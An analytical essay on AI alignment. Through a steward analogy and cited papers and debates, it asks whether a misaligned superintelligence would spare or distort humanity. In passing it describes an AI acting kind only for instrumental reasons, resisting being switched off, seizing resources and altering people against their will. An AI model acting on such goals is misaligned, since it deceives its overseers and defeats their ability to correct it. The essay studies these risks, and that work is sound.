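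An agent can still behave as if A were positive when it isn't. Suppose the woman will dismiss the steward if she goes hungry, and he values his job more than 15 extra coins in the bank. He buys three meals, as many as a steward who cared about her would buy. He would act differently from that steward only once she could no longer dismiss him. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their supplement to If Anyone Builds It that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily "95 percent nice", because it could have many other reasons for acting that way. If the good behaviour has always served the agent's other goals as well, it is no evidence that A is positive.

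The term also has to still be in the objective when the agent divides the resources, which may be much later. One participant in the online debate about slightly kind AIs expects AIs to build further AIs, and the ones best at seizing resources to spread fastest. A tiny concern for humans doesn't help an AI compete, so it could disappear over many generations unless the early AIs agree to stop competing.

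### What happens to things the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general form of the woman's mistake. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot changes the world to maximise a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of the attributes.

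The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if the woman still had any food, the steward could take a little away and save the money it cost. That would raise his only score, so he can't have reached a final state.

The theorem has three assumptions, and each can fail:

- The proxy always rises with every attribute it mentions. If the woman had told the steward to save 80 coins and no more, he would have no use for the other 20.
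- Every attribute uses up some of the shared budget. If she earned more when well fed, meals might pay for themselves.
- The proxy and the budget constraint are continuous, so the robot can always turn a small loss in one attribute into a small gain in another.

The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state "may not even be suboptimal", since the unmentioned attributes may matter very little.

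Their second theorem gives conditions for harm. It assumes compactness, meaning that for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or takes utility below that level. Maximising the proxy then eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that some attribute the proxy doesn't mention can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

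Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement brings each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. During the optimization, the true total rises before it falls, so an early rise doesn't show that the proxy includes everything the designers care about.

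### When maximising a proxy does harm

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He uses a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true utility. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is possible if

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the robot does harm or good. Beauty can't fall far enough in this world to do the damage the theorem describes.

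Compactness also excludes any utility function with a lowest value. The woman's score for meals can't drop below zero, so the steward's mistake can lower her U by at most 23 from the best division of the same coins, even though she starves.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its lowest value. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest value today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Both results are about where the robot ends up and don't indicate how long it takes to get there.

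Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, but it is useful because an analyst can check it one attribute at a time. Suppose the woman had two meals and 90 coins before she hired the steward, so U was 122. With no meals and 100 coins, U is only 100, and Actual Balance holds. If the steward finds another 30 coins, it fails, because U is then 130 with no food, and by her own formula she is better off than before. Actual Balance fails in the same way for any bounded want next to a linear term once the reachable total is large enough.

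A proxy can also include everything that matters and still represent it wrongly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They compare acting at random with competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and they expect the result to be catastrophic.

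They prove that, under their conditions, a safe objective has to contain an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. They also show that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They score every outcome between −1 and 1, so their proof doesn't depend on unlimited losses. It assumes that almost every arbitrary goal leads to a nearly worthless world, which seems plausible for a very capable agent but isn't proved. If they are right, an analyst can learn little about a weak AI's objective from its harmlessness, because a weak AI with a badly wrong objective would be harmless too.

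### Is it a rule instead of a term?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot has to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for the person. They admit this is hard to do when nobody has a full list of the attributes.

Such a requirement isn't a term in the sum. If the steward must provide three meals whatever else he does, he spends 15 coins on them even when a banked coin becomes worth ten times as much, whereas a steward who weighed her meals against his savings would stop buying them. An analyst can tell a requirement from a term by checking whether the behaviour changes when B changes. If it doesn't, the rule for dividing a budget doesn't apply, and what matters is how strictly the agent keeps to the requirement.

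Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the person to keep replacing the proxy as conditions change. Neth objects that this assumes she can measure every attribute and how much each one matters to her. If she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping the robot whenever things seem to be getting worse, but he accepts that the decline can be hard to notice and that an AI might resist being switched off.

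### Some human values, or all of them at a low weight

The agent may have a term that concerns humans and is fully satisfied by something humans wouldn't want. Low-resource substitutes such as simulated people are one example, but the problem remains when the agent devotes a lot of resources to real people.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between an AI that has only some human values and one that has all of them at a low weight. As an example of the first kind, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the one for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. (They don't expect this to happen. Engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could probably stop the AI before it acted.)

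Suppose a life's full score is its comfort multiplied by its freedom, each of which runs from 0 to 1 along the exponential curve with k = 10. B is 1, and the agent has plenty of resources. The table compares an agent that values the full score with one that values only comfort.

| Weight A | Values the full score: full score reached | Values comfort alone: comfort reached | Values comfort alone: full score reached |
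|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 79% | 90% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0% |

When the agent values the full score, a low weight leaves people with too little, and raising the weight corrects this. When it values only comfort, raising the weight makes people more comfortable but never gives them any freedom.

Only the agent with all the values fits the standard objective as analysts usually read it. In that objective, v(x) is the score for the best use of x units. An agent with the full set of human values agrees with us about the best use, so only the size of x is left to determine. The comfort-only agent also has a curve v, and the usual rule correctly predicts how many units it devotes to comfort. But its v measures only comfort, so "90 per cent satisfied" doesn't describe how well people are doing.

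*If Anyone Builds It* describes the low-weight case as one where human values become prominent "once other values are saturated". This assumes that the AI's other values do saturate. If one of them is linear, even a complete set of human values gets no resources when its weight is too low, as the top row shows.

The zeros in the last column appear because the full score multiplies comfort by freedom. If it were their average instead, the comfort-only agent would reach 45 per cent of the full score at A = 100. The harm from leaving out a value therefore depends on how much the other values are worth without it. People who think endless repetition would make a perfect day worthless should find the novelty example alarming, but partial loading is a much smaller loss for people who think the repeated day would still be half as good as a varied future.

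A value that sounds complete can still go wrong in the details. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a slight preference for free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous animals.

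A list of possible failures doesn't show how likely any of them is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody would have to write out every human value correctly, because an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean. They think humanity might one day build such an AI, but they doubt that today's training methods can produce it.

To check a case, an analyst can describe several outcomes that would bring v close to 1 and ask whether the people in them would object. If "it cares about humans" is too vague to determine which outcomes those are, v is not yet defined well enough to calculate with.

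### When one want changes how the agent serves another

In the standard objective, what the agent does with x has no effect on the value of y. If it does have an effect, the objective needs a cross-term:

U = A·v(x) + B·y + C·h(x, y)

Suppose the woman's bank runs a canteen. For each meal she buys there instead of cooking at home, the bank pays her a thousandth of her savings. Meals cost 5 coins either way, but she values each home-cooked meal slightly more, by 0.1. The cross-term C is then 0.001 times the number of canteen meals times her savings.

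| | With 100 coins | With 1,000 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Meals she buys | 3 | 3 |
| Coins spent on meals, x | 15 | 15 |
| Bonus for each canteen meal | 0.085 | 0.985 |
| Extra value of each home-cooked meal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Where she eats | At home | At the canteen |

She buys three meals in both cases, because even with the larger bonus a fourth would add only about 3 and cost 5. An analyst who left out the cross-term would get the amount right at both levels of wealth but be wrong about what she eats when she is rich. Her liking for home cooking hasn't changed, but the bonus grows with her savings and eventually outweighs it.

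Soares expects something like this to happen to an AI's concern for people. In reply to Greenblatt's notes, he wrote that weak preferences about humans "would probably get distorted" and that the people now alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. If changing people in some way would help the AI's other projects even slightly, it can change them while still setting aside the same resources for humanity.

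The comparison with conservationists in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same structure. Conservationists would still decide how much land to protect based on their wish to preserve nature, but their other values would change what lived on it.

In an exchange with Christiano, Soares said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on a version of their future in which they also learned the meaning of friendship.

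Cross-terms can also favour people. An AI might value human creations only if the people who make them live freely, which would give it a further reason to leave them alone. The argument from distortion therefore needs a reason to expect that the AI's other wants favour altered people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that humanity as it is now is one of very many possible arrangements, so it would be a coincidence if it suited the AI's other wants best. This is a good argument if the AI is indifferent between original and altered people, since even a tiny cross-term would then determine which it chooses. The argument is weaker if the AI specifically wants people to stay as they are, because the cross-term would have to outweigh that preference.

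### Other terms about the same people

The woman values her grandfather's table at 40 because he built it, and the dealer offers 30 coins for the wood, so on that basis she keeps it. But the table also reminds her of a bitter family quarrel, which counts for −45. Its total value to her is then −5, so she would let the dealer have it for nothing.

If D is the strength of such an opposing term, the agent keeps an object when

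A − D > the opportunity cost

When D is larger than A, the agent gets rid of the object even if keeping it takes no resources. The argument that sparing humans would take very few resources then gives no reason to expect the agent to spare them.

Christiano sets this possibility aside when he argues that AIs would probably be slightly kind. He is arguing against the claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms. When another participant pointed out that an AI could have stronger preferences about humans that outweighed its kindness, he agreed and named spite as an example.

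An opposing term can arise without hostility. One commenter compared the AI's position with how people treat farm animals. Humanity spends more than a millionth of its resources on animal welfare, but far more on meat, eggs and cheese. People do care about animals, but anyone who looked only at that term would expect cows to live much better lives than they do. Another commenter suggested that an AI might have small preferences for what to do with Earth, such as making its economy grow or filling it with rewarding work for an AI assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI can destroy Earth and still keep people alive with few resources. This addresses preferences about the planet, but not preferences about the people themselves.

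Opposing terms also weaken Christiano's argument from the messiness of an AI's preferences. He reasons that the more separate pieces those preferences have, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of the pieces are kind. But more pieces also make it more likely that some are unkind, and the outcome depends on the balance between them. If kind and unkind pieces were equally common and equally strong, adding more wouldn't make a favourable balance more likely.

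Christiano has reasons to expect more kind pieces than unkind ones. AI systems learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and they train in a setting where kindness to humans is a good strategy. These reasons come from how people make AIs, so the argument doesn't depend on the messiness.

### Respect for what existing people want

An AI's concern for what existing people want would pass most of these checks. If the AI gave that concern some weight, a world of comfortable prisoners or humans altered against their will would score badly, because the people in it would have refused it.

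Greenblatt thinks a small preference of this type is reasonably likely to arise even if developers make no serious effort beyond what is commercially useful. He again bases this on how he expects people would treat aliens who wanted to be left alone.

A commenter objected that this is a very narrow target among all the minds that could exist. The commenter wrote that the alignment problem would be 90 per cent solved if there were good reason to think an AI had a decent chance of being like this. Greenblatt answered that humans give some weight to other agents' wishes even though the target is narrow. The commenter thought Greenblatt was generalising from a single example, since minds that develop in different circumstances should have different desires.

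Another participant replied that counting possible minds doesn't give the probability of building a particular kind, because developers don't pick minds at random and are trying to make ones like their own. That seems right, so calling the target "narrow" doesn't by itself tell us much about how likely developers are to hit it. But the reply doesn't show that training reaches this target, and the commenter pointed out that developers grow AIs by a process they don't fully understand.

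People's respect for others has limits too. A different commenter described a planet of conscious beings whose firmest moral belief is that they should build a machine to turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. These humans would still respect the beings' wishes, but their concern for the children would outweigh that respect.

Soares objects that "satisfying preferences" has many meanings. An AI that satisfied a baby's preferences might never let it grow up. People might also agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Christiano answers that someone who tries to help and finds that the recipient hates the help will usually try something else. He adds that respecting preferences in practice often includes respecting autonomy, and that an AI doesn't need a perfect theory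 of what people would want in order to avoid killing them all.

Christiano and Soares are partly arguing about different outcomes. Nearly every reading of "what people want" rules out killing everyone, so Christiano's argument needs only a rough version of respect. A future that people would still endorse after thousands of years requires a much more exact version, and Soares's examples are harder to answer for that outcome. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an unfriendly AI might keep humans alive but warp them in some direction it prefers.
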